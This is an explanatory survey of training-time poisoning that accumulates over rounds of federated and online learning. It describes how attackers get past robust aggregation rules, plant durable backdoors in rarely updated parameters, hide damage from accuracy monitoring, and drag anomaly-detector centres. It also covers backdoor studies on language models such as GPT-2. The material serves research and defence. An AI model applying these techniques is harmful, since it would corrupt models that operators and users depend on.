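# Poisoning attacks that accumulate over successive training updates

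## Training in rounds and who can tamper with it

A poisoning attack damages a machine learning model by tampering with its training. Much early research assumed that the attacker adds bad examples to a fixed dataset before training and has no further influence. But many deployed models keep training. Recommendation services update their models on user feedback, and phone keyboards improve with contributions from very large numbers of phones. Each contribution changes the model slightly, so an attacker who supplies some of them can spread the damage over hundreds of updates and keep each contribution small or ordinary enough to pass a filter.

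### The training loop

A model's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. Even a small network that recognises handwritten digits can have about 1.7 million of them. A loss function measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some data, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the parameters increases the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, computes the gradient again for the new parameters, and repeats.

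In online learning, the operator takes such a step on each new batch of data as it arrives. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, point out that this helps an attacker considerably, because the batches are processed in order and the attacker can choose each poisoned one after looking at the current state of the model. Training on a stored dataset instead shuffles the bad examples among the good ones.

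*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning so that phones could train a shared model without uploading anyone's photos or messages. In each round of training, a central server sends the current shared model, called the global model, to a random selection of devices, called clients. Each client runs gradient descent on its own data and sends back its update, which is the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received. The server combines the updates using a formula called the aggregation rule and adds the result to the global model. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a realistic phone deployment would have ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in a typical round.

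The same bookkeeping covers both settings. Write w^t for the parameters after round t (the superscript is a round number, not a power), w^0 for the starting model, and g^t for the combined update in round t. Each round sets w^t = w^(t−1) + g^t, so after T rounds

w^T = w^0 + g^1 + g^2 + … + g^T.

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) starts from this identity, on which all accumulation depends. In online learning, g^t is the gradient on batch t multiplied by −β, where β is the learning rate. In federated learning, g^t is the output of the server's aggregation rule, applied to the n clients' updates g_1^t, …, g_n^t in that round.

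The sum does not discount old updates, so a malicious change from round 3 remains in w^T unless a later update cancels it. The identity is exact, but its terms are not independent, because honest clients compute their later gradients at the damaged model. Those gradients usually point back towards lower loss, so an attacker has to damage the model faster than honest clients repair it.

### How the server combines updates

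The standard rule for combining client updates is a plain average, usually weighted by how much data each client holds. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that this rule gives no protection against a client that can send any update it likes. Suppose ten equally weighted clients take part and the nine honest updates add up to S. If the tenth client sends 10U − S, the average is exactly U, for any U the attacker chooses. Robust rules try to limit this influence.

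- The coordinate-wise median treats every parameter separately and takes the middle of the values that the clients propose for it.
- The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It drops a set number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both of these rules.
- Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps a single client's update. It scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of malicious clients to tolerate, and picks the lowest score. It needs n to be larger than 2f + 2. Multi-Krum averages several well-scoring updates.
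- Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a threshold M down to length M, leaves shorter ones alone, and then averages.
- FLTrust gives the server a small clean dataset of its own, with fewer than 100 examples in the tests by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*. The server computes its own update from this data, weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches (zero if it points the opposite way), and rescales all of them to the length of the server's update.

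An example in *Fall of Empires* (2019) shows how an attack can get past a robust rule. Three honest clients propose −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for one parameter, so their mean is 0.1. Two malicious clients propose −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is close to the honest mean but has the wrong sign. The table below shows the results of applying the other rules to the same five numbers. Its last column gives each rule's accuracy with no attacker present. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues measured these accuracies in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, spread over 1,000 clients.

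| Rule | Result on the five numbers | CIFAR-10 accuracy, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | −1.14 | 86.6% |
| Median | −0.1 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean (two dropped at each end) | −0.1 | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping (threshold 0.3) | −0.06 | 86.6% |
| Krum | needs at least seven updates | 46.9% |
| FLTrust (server's own update 0.1) | 0.1 | not measured |

Two malicious clients out of five is a high proportion, and using a single parameter makes FLTrust look more effective than it would with many, because an update's direction is then just its sign. Still, the median, the trimmed mean and clipping all reduce a large error to a small one in the wrong direction, and an attacker can accumulate small errors over many rounds.

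Yin and colleagues give a guarantee that covers all rounds together. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, the trimmed mean ends with an error of order α/√s + 1/√(sn), up to logarithmic factors. Here α is the malicious share, n the number of machines and s the number of examples on each. Adding machines shrinks the second term but not the first, and they show that no algorithm can do better. Under those assumptions, the error that an attack can accumulate over the rounds is bounded. Xie and colleagues object that the assumptions often fail in federated learning, and that a bounded change in parameters need not mean a small change in error rate. The assumptions fail, for example, when data is uneven, and a malicious update is harder to distinguish when honest clients differ a lot. *SoK*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), benchmarks 17 defences. Several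 kept average accuracy near 80% or above against model poisoning when all clients held similar data. With dissimilar data only FLTrust did, and the next best averaged around 66%.

Federated systems can protect clients' privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) notes that the server then cannot check individual updates for anomalies. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust all require access to individual updates. Clipping could still work if clients proved cryptographically that their updates were short enough, but in 2019 Sun and colleagues described efficient ways of doing this as an open research area.

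All of these rules are memoryless. They look at the current round's updates and keep no record of what each client sent before.

### What attackers control, know and want

In online learning, the attacker controls some of the incoming data. In federated learning, it controls malicious clients, either genuine devices it has taken over or fake clients it has created. A data poisoning attacker changes only the examples on those clients and lets the normal software compute the update, so it can send only updates that some dataset would produce. A model poisoning attacker writes the update directly and can send any list of numbers.

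Researchers disagree most about how many clients an attacker can plausibly control. In attack papers, the attacker commonly controls up to 25% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, point out that for a keyboard with a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. They argue for at most 0.1% under data poisoning and 0.01% under model poisoning, assuming that operators keep fake accounts out. Xie and colleagues consider fake clients the practical threat because software can simulate phones. By default, they add 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones.

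The share of malicious clients is especially important for slow attacks because it determines how often they can contribute an update. With 50 clients drawn per round, a 0.01% share puts a malicious client into about one round in 200. In the default set-up of Xie and colleagues, the server draws 144 clients every round, and about 24 of them are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested long exposure by running their strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. The attacks did no harm under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and reduced accuracy by less than 5% under norm clipping. This is good evidence that slow poisoning does little damage at small shares, but it is weaker evidence about attacks designed for the long run, because the tested attacks optimised each round's update separately.

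Attackers also differ in what they know. A data poisoning attacker may never see the model. A model poisoning attacker sees the global model at least in the rounds when the server selects one of the attacker's clients. Stronger attacks need more information. The Fang attack, a standard comparison in this field, uses the other clients' updates and works best when the attacker also knows the aggregation rule. Xie and colleagues' PoisonedFL attack uses only the sequence of global models. Defence papers often assume the attacker knows everything. Cao and colleagues, for example, let the attacker read every client's data and updates, reasoning that a defence should be tested against strong attacks.

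An untargeted attack is meant to raise the model's error on inputs in general. A backdoor attack makes the model behave as the attacker chooses on particular inputs, leaving its behaviour on others unchanged. Sun and colleagues give the example of a text model that suggests one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". They consider untargeted attacks easier to detect, since overall performance drops. Shejwalkar and colleagues disagree, at least for mild attacks, because an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85%. Both can be right, since a sudden drop is visible against the model's earlier performance, while an attack that holds performance down from the first round leaves no undamaged history for comparison.

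### Accumulation and the constraints on it

Accumulation is the build-up over many rounds of an effect that no single malicious update could produce. The simplest case is norm clipping, where the server limits each update to length M before averaging. If it averages n updates, f malicious clients can contribute at most fM/n to the average in one round. With five malicious clients among 100 and M = 1, that limit is 0.05. Over 1,000 rounds, they can directly contribute at most 50, and they reach that total only if all five take part in every round and their updates always point the same way.

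Three kinds of constraint on the attacker recur in the research, and they do different jobs.

**A limit on each update.** This limit applies within a single round and may restrict the update's length, as above, or its distance from the honest updates. The attacker stays within it to get past the aggregation rule. Sun and colleagues studied backdoor attacks under a length limit and noted that an attacker with several rounds might find better strategies than the ones they tried.

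An attacker can require its updates to raise the same parameters and lower the same parameters in every round, as in PoisonedFL, so that the updates do not cancel each other out. The attacker imposes this constraint on itself, and it could expose the attack, because a server that keeps records could look for clients whose direction never changes.

One constraint on the attacker is to keep the global model's visible accuracy above a floor, whatever the individual updates look like. In the accumulative poisoning attack of Pang and colleagues, the loss on a set of validation examples may rise by no more than a tolerance γ during the preparatory phase. An operator who monitors accuracy therefore sees nothing alarming until that phase is over.

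More than one of these constraints can apply to an attack at once. An unconstrained attacker can send an update of any size in any direction, and this attack is the usual baseline.

### Measuring the damage

The basic measure of harm is the test error rate, the fraction of held-out inputs that the model gets wrong; accuracy is the fraction it gets right. Interpreting an error rate requires knowing the number of classes, because random guessing is wrong 90% of the time with ten equally common classes and 99% with a hundred. For backdoors, researchers report both ordinary accuracy and the attack success rate, which is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output.

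Shejwalkar and colleagues define attack impact as the best accuracy the model reaches in any round without the attack, minus the best it reaches in any round under attack. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9%, an impact of 3.7 percentage points. This measure suits attacks that lower accuracy throughout training. It would almost entirely miss an attack that lets the model reach high accuracy and then lowers it at the end, like the one in which Pang and colleagues took a model from 82.09% accuracy to 27.66% in a single step.

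## The geometry of repeated pushes: when they add up and when they cancel

Whether repeated malicious updates add up depends on how honest training responds to the earlier damage, and that response depends on the shape of the loss. A one-parameter model shows most of this behaviour.

### A model with one parameter

Call the parameter x and let the honest clients' loss be (μ/2)x². The best value is x = 0, and the model starts there. The gradient at x is μx, so μ, the curvature, sets how quickly the gradient grows as the model moves away from its best value. In every round the server takes a step of size β = 0.01 against the average gradient. The malicious clients shift that average by b_t, which has size 0.2 after all averaging and filtering. Then

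x_(t+1) = x_t − β(μx_t − b_t) = (1 − βμ)x_t + βb_t.

The attacker therefore moves the parameter by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 per round, while honest gradients remove a fraction βμ of the accumulated offset.

If the push always has the same sign, so that b_t = b = 0.2, the offset grows until the two effects balance at x = b/μ. The whole path from x = 0 is

x_T = (b/μ)(1 − (1 − βμ)^T).

With μ = 1, the offset reaches 0.127 after 100 rounds and settles at 0.2. Attacking for longer adds nothing.

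Now let the attacker push just as hard but pick the sign at random in each round. The average offset is zero, so the quantity to follow is the variance V, the average squared offset. Each new sign is independent of everything before it, which gives

V_(t+1) = (1 − βμ)²V_t + β²b².

V levels off at βb²/(μ(2 − βμ)). With μ = 1, this is about 0.0002, so the typical offset, √V, is about 0.014. The constant push gets 14 times as far with updates of the same size. Because the sizes match, a memoryless rule cannot use them to distinguish the two attackers.

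When μ = 0, the loss is flat and honest gradients don't undo any of the pushes. A thousand identical pushes then move the parameter by 1,000 × 0.002 = 2.0. If the pushes have random signs instead, the variance of the total offset after T pushes is β²b²T, so the typical offset after a thousand pushes is 0.002 × √1,000, or about 0.06.

The table adds two curvatures between these extremes. All offsets and losses are for the end of a 1,000-round attack.

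| Curvature μ | Offset, constant push | Typical offset, random signs | Honest loss, constant push | Offset remaining 500 rounds after the attack stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 0.042 | 0.080 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 1.90 | 0.060 | 0.018 | 95% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.063 | 0 | 100% |

So the accumulated shift levels off where the loss curves and grows linearly only where the loss is flat. How flat it must be depends on the length of the attack, because the restoring pull needs roughly 1/(βμ) rounds to take effect. That is 100 rounds when μ = 1 and 10,000 rounds when μ = 0.01, so for an attack of only 1,000 rounds, a loss with curvature 0.01 is almost flat.

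The column of losses shows, however, that the most harmful curvature in this example is intermediate, near 0.1. The attacker can move the model furthest in a perfectly flat direction, but by definition this does not reduce accuracy on honest data. In a steep direction the model hardly moves. An untargeted attacker therefore needs directions with some curvature, but little enough that the model can still move far along them. A backdoor attacker has an easier problem, because it can use a direction that strongly affects inputs carrying the trigger without affecting honest data.

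### Many parameters at once

With many parameters, curvature becomes a matrix, the Hessian H, which holds the second derivatives of the loss. Near its lowest point the loss is approximately ½xᵀHx, where x is now a list of offsets. Along each eigenvector of H, the offset follows the one-parameter formula with its own μ. After an attack stops, the components of its total offset along steep directions vanish quickly, while those along flat directions remain.

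*FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) derives a version of this for federated learning. It defines the attack's effect, δ_t, as the difference between the model that training would have produced without the attack and the model it did produce. In rounds with no malicious clients, each local training step on an honest client multiplies this effect by (I − βH), where I is the identity matrix and H is that client's Hessian, and the server then averages the results. An effect that lies in the kernel of every client's Hessian, meaning Hδ = 0 for each client, passes through these rounds unchanged.

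To test the explanation, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier for small pictures of clothing on 100 devices, five of them malicious, and estimated Hδ after each of ten attacks. The first attack, in round 5, had a value of 3.56, and its effect faded rapidly. The other nine had values between 0 and 0.07, as the theory predicts for attacks that last. However, the one attack that faded was also the earliest, and the model was presumably still changing fast for other reasons at that point, which weakens the evidence.

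Their defence is a better test of whether the attack's effect is concentrated in flat directions. Honest clients estimate which parameters have little curvature and add random noise only to those during local training. In the experiments, five of the ten participants in each attack round were malicious and tried to make the model misclassify a single image. The effect lasted more than ten rounds under both the median and the trimmed mean. The targeted noise removed it within one round when clients held similar data and within five when they did not, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Noise spread over all parameters, with the same loss of accuracy, failed to remove it within five rounds in the first case and ten in the second. The advantage of targeting the noise suggests that the attack's effect was concentrated in flat directions.

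Two other findings fit the same account. The defence was harder when clients had dissimilar data. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a client with only a few classes trains only part of the network, which leaves more directions flat. An attack on ten images also faded sooner than an attack on one, lasting only five to eight rounds under the median. They attribute this to the larger set of parameter changes that ten images require.

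### From drift to wrong predictions

An untargeted attacker that doesn't know which directions are steep can still do damage by moving the model a long way in a random direction, as Xie and colleagues do with PoisonedFL. In the quadratic picture, a random move of length R raises the loss on average by R²/2 times the average curvature over all directions. Most directions in a large network are nearly flat, so that average is small and a short move does little. A long move can do much more, because a random direction has a small component along every steep one and the damage grows with the square of the distance. If the attacker keeps to one direction, R grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, and the added loss grows as T² before honest clients respond. If it picks a new random direction each round, R grows only as √T and the added loss as T.

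A higher loss still does not necessarily mean more wrong answers. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin of an input is the gap between its two highest logits, and the prediction changes only when that gap closes. *Can Quantum Federated Learning Withstand Circuit-Level Backdoors?* (Mathur, Ruknuddin and Gupta, 2026) uses margins to connect bounded drift to lost accuracy. The paper's models contain small quantum circuits, simulated on ordinary computers, but this part of the argument applies to any classifier with logits.

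They assume that the logits are Lipschitz in the parameters, so moving the parameters a distance ‖δ‖ changes each logit by at most L_f‖δ‖, for some constant L_f. In the worst case the top logit falls by that amount while the runner-up rises by it, so the margin shrinks by at most 2L_f‖δ‖. If the drift can change any logit by at most 0.05, an input whose top class leads by 0.3 keeps its label, but one whose top class leads by 0.08 may lose it. They also assume that at least a share ϖ of test inputs have margins within this 2L_f‖δ‖ bound.

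Mathur and colleagues conclude from these assumptions that at least a share ϖ of predictions will flip, but this does not follow. The Lipschitz assumption limits how much the logits can change but sets no minimum, so the proof shows only that inputs inside the band could flip and that inputs outside it cannot. This puts an upper limit on the share of predictions that flip. For an input inside the band to flip, the drift must also point in the right direction. To a first approximation, the drift changes the margin by the inner product of δ with the margin's gradient, and this change must be negative and larger in magnitude than the margin. A long drift in a direction that barely affects the logits can therefore leave every prediction unchanged.

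They also bound the drift. As with norm clipping, a share q of equally weighted clients sending updates of length at most r can add at most qr to the average per round. Assuming a smooth loss, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, they derive

new distance ≤ (1 + βL) × old distance + βqr,

where "distance" is the gap between the attacked model and the unattacked one, and β is the server's step size. The bound is very loose. Put in the numbers from the one-parameter example (L = 1, β = 0.01, qr = 0.2) and after 1,000 rounds it allows a distance of about 4,200, where the actual offset is 0.2. The reason is that smoothness alone permits negative curvature. In such directions honest training carries the model further from its old position instead of pulling it back, and the bound has to cover that case in every round.

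Mathur and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the size of the drift is not a reliable measure of damage. With 20 clients and plain averaging, one malicious client using the strongest of their four attacks cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.65% to 40.95%. Accuracy was 74.61% with two malicious clients and 80.33% with six. Each added attacker raises the bound on the drift, but one attacker did more damage than two or six. They attribute this pattern to uneven data across clients.

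In one simple case, we can work out exactly how drift leads to wrong predictions. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) considers a linear model that trains on a stream of data while an attacker mixes each true label with a false one, with the false label making up a share *a* of the mix. With very large batches the loss is quadratic, so the drift saturates and the model's weights settle at a fraction *a* of the way from the correct weights to the attacker's target. If the target is the correct model with every sign reversed, the weights settle at (1 − 2*a*) times the correct ones. As *a* rises towards one half, the outputs shrink but keep their signs, so accuracy stays at 100%. Just past one half, every output changes sign and accuracy falls to zero.

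All the margins close at the same moment here, which is peculiar to this set-up. Margiotta and colleagues nevertheless found a similarly abrupt fall in accuracy, near the predicted attack strength, in a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. With small batches, the weights fluctuate and the transition becomes smoother. This is a concern for operators because a model can drift almost halfway to the attacker's target without losing accuracy.

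### Where the quadratic picture fails

Unlike a quadratic, a neural network's loss has curvature that varies from place to place, so a direction that is flat at the current model may steepen a short distance away. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how far a language model can move before this matters. They added random noise to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and scored the result on standard tests. Its coding score was 0.88 with no noise, 0.86 with a typical change per weight of 0.002, 0.80 at 0.003, 0.54 at 0.0045 and zero at 0.006. If the decline had been quadratic and reached zero at 0.006, the model would have lost a quarter of its score at 0.003, but it lost only about a tenth. Scores on tests of mathematics and basic knowledge did not change with noise up to 0.0015.

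Chen and colleagues call the stable region a basin. It grows with model size. The 32-billion-weight version's basin is nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight version's, and the half-billion-weight version hardly has one. The basin appears when they count correct answers, but the landscape is smooth when they measure the likelihood that the model assigns to the answers. This is roughly what one would expect from margins, since the likelihood can worsen for a long time before an answer changes. They argue that margins are not the full explanation, because inside the basin the model often rewords its reasoning and still reaches the right result. If pushes accumulate slowly, an operator who tracks only test scores will probably notice the drift late, while one who also tracks the loss may notice it earlier.

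Random directions do less damage than the worst ones. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction, the model lost all its capabilities at the smallest distance they plotted. They also prove a guarantee that covers every direction, for a model that adds fresh random noise to its weights before answering. With their figures for Qwen2.5-7B on a safety test (noise of 0.003 per weight and a score of at least 0.9 under that noise), the score is guaranteed to stay above one half as long as the total move is shorter than about 0.004. The noise itself has a total length of about 250, more than 60,000 times as long, and the model still scores at least 0.9 with it. We can therefore infer very little about the damage from a limit on the length of the accumulated drift unless we also know something about its direction.

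### Backdoors in parameters that honest clients rarely change

Most backdoors disappear once the attacker stops sending updates. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a model in which the backdoor depends on one changed weight. If honest clients also use that weight, any later round may overwrite the change, so the chance that it survives falls with every round.

Neurotoxin avoids the weights that later updates are likely to overwrite. A small share of the parameters accounts for most of the length of a typical combined update. Neurotoxin uses the previous round's combined update to predict the next one, identifies the few per cent of parameters that changed most, and trains the backdoor using only the others. This limits what the attacker can change in each round, but later rounds are less likely to undo the effect.

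This resembles a search for flat directions, but imperfectly. A parameter can have a small gradient because the loss is flat or because the parameter is already at the bottom of a steep valley, where honest training would quickly reverse any push. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and the noise tends to be larger in steep directions, which probably makes the forecast more useful.

Zhang and colleagues measure durability by lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves during which the backdoor still works on at least half of the triggered inputs. Their main experiment used norm clipping and trained a small next-word model on Reddit posts, with ten of 8,000 simulated devices taking part in each round. One malicious device took part in each of 40 rounds. For three sets of trigger phrases, Neurotoxin lengthened the lifespan from 11 rounds to 67, from 17 to 70 and from 18 to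 54. In a larger run with 100 devices per round and one malicious device in each of 150 rounds, the lifespan rose from 56 rounds to 154.

The gain depends on how many parameters the attacker avoids. These are the lifespans after an attack of 80 rounds:

| Parameters avoided | Trigger set 1 | Trigger set 2 | Trigger set 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
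| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

Avoiding a few per cent of the parameters helps a great deal, but avoiding half is worse than avoiding none, because too few remain for the model to learn the backdoor well.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the curvature of the backdoor's own loss, which captures how sensitive the backdoor is to changes that honest clients make elsewhere in the model. On CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of that loss's Hessian fell from 899 to 210 with Neurotoxin, and the backdoor's lifespan rose from 116 rounds to 405. A durable backdoor seems to need flatness in both senses, so that honest training does not reverse the attacker's changes and the backdoor tolerates the changes that honest training makes. The evidence for the second requirement is a correlation across a handful of runs.

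Backdoors fade sooner when the attacker skips rounds, because honest clients undo part of the attack in between. When the attacker took part only in every other round, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 11 and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 51. When the server added noise to all parameters, Neurotoxin's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41, proportionally more than the ordinary backdoor's, which fell from 17 to 13. This agrees with the FL-WBC results, since added noise has the most effect on parameters that honest clients rarely disturb.

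On GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, ordinary backdoors were much easier to insert and lasted longer than on the small Reddit model, and Neurotoxin did not significantly improve on them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are harder to clean by further training. A larger model plausibly has more directions that honest data does not constrain, but the two models also have quite different architectures, so comparing them cannot show whether this is the cause.

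### Durability in more recent work

By 2025 researchers were reporting backdoors that last much longer than Neurotoxin's, mostly because they change what the model learns about the trigger. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the trigger during training so that the model's output on a triggered input differs as much as possible from its output on the clean one. This is meant to separate the backdoor from the main task, so that honest updates to the main task don't weaken it. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with dissimilar client data and a defence called FLAME, which clusters updates and adds noise, and removed all malicious clients after 400 rounds. Neurotoxin's success rate then declined gradually, while the new attack's stayed high for more than 1,000 rounds. Neurotoxin also lasted longer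 when it used the adjusted trigger, which suggests that the choice of trigger and the choice of parameters contribute separately to durability.

The comparison may be unfair to Neurotoxin, because Wang and colleagues say their version updates only the top 5% of parameters, whereas the original avoids the top ones. An adjusted trigger also gets some of its effect from responses the model already has, so its continued success may depend less on lasting parameter changes than the curves suggest.

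*SPA* (2025) reports a similar result for an attack that aligns the model's internal features for triggered inputs with those of the attacker's chosen class. Three malicious clients were active from round 2,000 to round 2,100, and the server used no defence. The backdoor then kept a success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds, until the experiment ended at round 3,000. Most of the older attacks in the comparison faded quickly.

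Restricting the update to rarely changed parameters gave a much weaker result in a test on surveillance video. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) simulated four agencies, one of them malicious, jointly training a detector of crimes and accidents. The trigger is a natural condition, low light, in which the attacker wants the detector to miss incidents. The attacker changes only the 5% to 25% of parameters that training has updated least. Under plain averaging, attacking in every round produced a peak success rate of 77.1% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.5%. Attacking intermittently produced a peak of 56.7% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%, which is within the normal fluctuation in such training.

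Once the attack stopped, success rates fell quickly and then levelled off. Across all 20 configurations, the backdoor's success rate was at or above 50% for at most ten more rounds, at or above 40% for at most 27, and at or above 25% for between 272 and 387. A mixture of steep and flat directions would produce this pattern, with the steep components disappearing in a few dozen rounds and the flat ones lasting for hundreds. These backdoors barely lasted by Neurotoxin's 50% standard, so how durable a backdoor appears depends heavily on the threshold used.

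Kaur and colleagues conclude that intermittent attacks are more durable than continuous ones, but their counts are less decisive. Under plain averaging, the success rate of intermittent attacks stayed above 25% for 336 rounds on average, compared with 301 for continuous attacks. Under FedProx, a variant of federated training that penalises each client for moving far from the global model, the order reverses, with 308 rounds for intermittent attacks and 316 for continuous ones. These durations are also hard to interpret because even an unattacked detector will miss some incidents in the dark, and those misses count towards the success rate.

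## Poisoned data streams and attacks planned ahead

Some of the earliest exact results on how poisoning accumulates come from computer security. An anomaly detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. Normal traffic changes over time, so operators retrain the detector on recent traffic, and anyone who can send traffic can influence what it learns. For the simplest detectors, researchers can calculate exactly how far an attacker can shift them over many rounds of retraining.

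### Dragging the centre of a detector

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) analyses a detector that treats each item of traffic as a point in space. The detector averages its training points to find a centre and draws a sphere of fixed radius r around it. It accepts points inside the sphere, flags those outside, and adds only accepted points to its training data.

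The attacker wants to get a point A accepted, such as an intrusion, that the detector currently rejects because it lies outside the sphere. The attacker sends points at the edge of the sphere, on the side facing A. The detector accepts them and retrains, which moves its centre towards A and lets the attacker place the next points a little further out. Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. If A starts three radii from the centre, the sphere reaches it when D = 2.

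Suppose first that the attacker supplies all the training data. If it sends everything before a single retraining, the centre moves one radius, however many points it sends. If it spreads 27 points over four retrainings, with running totals of 1, 3, 9 and 27, the centre moves three radii. If the detector retrains after every point, 11 points are enough to move the centre that far. Retraining more often reduces the number of points needed because earlier points stay in the average and make the centre harder to move.

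A detector in real use also holds honest data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, start with n honest points and a detector that never deletes anything. The i-th attack point then moves the centre by r/(n + i), and adding up these steps gives

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. Kloft and Laskov credit Nelson and Joseph (2006) with this result and give a new proof.

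The protection has a price, since a detector that never forgets also becomes very slow to follow honest changes in traffic. Practical detectors keep a fixed number of points, n, and drop an old one whenever a new one arrives. In the easiest version to analyse, the new point x replaces a copy of the current centre c, so that the new centre is c + (x − c)/n. An attack point at the edge of the sphere now moves the centre by r/n every time, and

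D = i/n.

The number of attack points needed is now proportional to the distance. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average, but dropping the oldest is worse for the defender. After a long attack, the centre is the average of the last n attack points, each of which was one radius ahead of the centre when the attacker sent it. Those points are n/2 steps old on average, so the centre moves one radius every n/2 steps, twice the earlier speed.

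Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule that drops the stored point nearest to the new one, which keeps the stored data varied. They simulated 500 attack points against a detector holding 100 points, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions. The centre still moved at a steady rate, which rose with the number of dimensions. In high dimensions, this rule was less secure than the simple version above.

### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

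Full control is an extreme assumption. Let the attacker supply a fraction ν of the incoming points, and let the honest points average out at the original centre. With the simple replacement rule, the expected displacement changes with each new point by

(1/n)(ν − (1 − ν)D).

This has the same form as the one-parameter model in the previous section, with a constant push from the attacker and a growing pull from honest data, so the displacement saturates. Kloft and Laskov prove that after i points its expected value is

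(1 − c_i) · ν/(1 − ν), where c_i = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i.

An attacker who controls 10% of the traffic moves the centre by 0.11 radii on average, even if the attack continues forever. The table compares the three cases for a detector with n = 1,000.

| Displacement needed | Points needed, nothing deleted | Points needed, fixed window | Share of traffic the attacker must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
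| 0.5 radii | 650 | 500 | 33% |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 3 | 19,090 | 3,000 | 75% |
| 5 | 147,400 | 5,000 | 83% |

The middle columns assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. The limit ν/(1 − ν) doesn't depend on the window size n, so a larger window only slows the attack down. Stopping it requires a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic.

This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest point throughout. In reality, a sphere that has moved no longer covers some of the honest traffic. The detector rejects those points, which raises the false alarm rate and weakens the pull back to the original centre. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse an operator who limits false alarms, for example by suspending learning when there are too many. They prove that such limits put a strict upper bound on the attacker's gain, and their tests on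 real web traffic and exploits agreed closely with the bounds.

### Which examples to change

The attacker's best move against the detector is obvious and is the same at every step. The choice is harder when the attacker can change only a few examples in a long stream and must decide which. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies this problem for a linear classifier that takes one gradient step per example. The attacker may change at most K examples, and the learner forces every feature into a fixed range, so no single example can be extreme.

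They distinguish two goals. In the "semi-online" case, the attacker cares only about the classifier at the end of the stream, as when a company trains a model on a stream and then deploys it. In the "fully-online" case, the classifier is in use throughout, and the attacker wants to maximise its total error over the stream.

The experiments used streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including spam emails and handwritten 1s and 7s. Wang and Chaudhuri compared three ways of choosing which positions in the stream to alter. The first repeatedly alters whichever example currently has the most influence on the attacker's objective. The second finds the best unbroken run of K examples. The third, which they call "teach-and-reinforce", makes some of its changes at the start of the stream and spreads the rest evenly over what remains. The first two generally worked best against the final classifier,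 and teach-and-reinforce was best when errors counted throughout the stream. On every dataset except an artificial two-dimensional one, these attacks clearly beat an attacker who ignored the order of the data and one who simply flipped labels.

The best positions for attacks in the stream depended on the learner's step size. If the step size was constant or shrank slowly (as 1/√t at step t), attacks on the final classifier concentrated near the end of the stream, as one would expect if later honest examples undo earlier damage. If the step size shrank quickly, as 1/t, the attacks moved to the beginning and were more effective.

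That last result differs from the one for detectors, where shrinking steps protected the system, because here the attacker can control the large early steps. A detector with 1,000 honest points in memory gives the first attack point a weight of about 1/1,000. Wang and Chaudhuri's learner also starts from clean data, in the form of a trained classifier, but with the fast schedule on handwritten digits, roughly the first 15 of the 400 examples account for half of the total step size. An attacker who controls those examples can change the classifier a lot, and the later steps are too small for honest data to repair the damage quickly.

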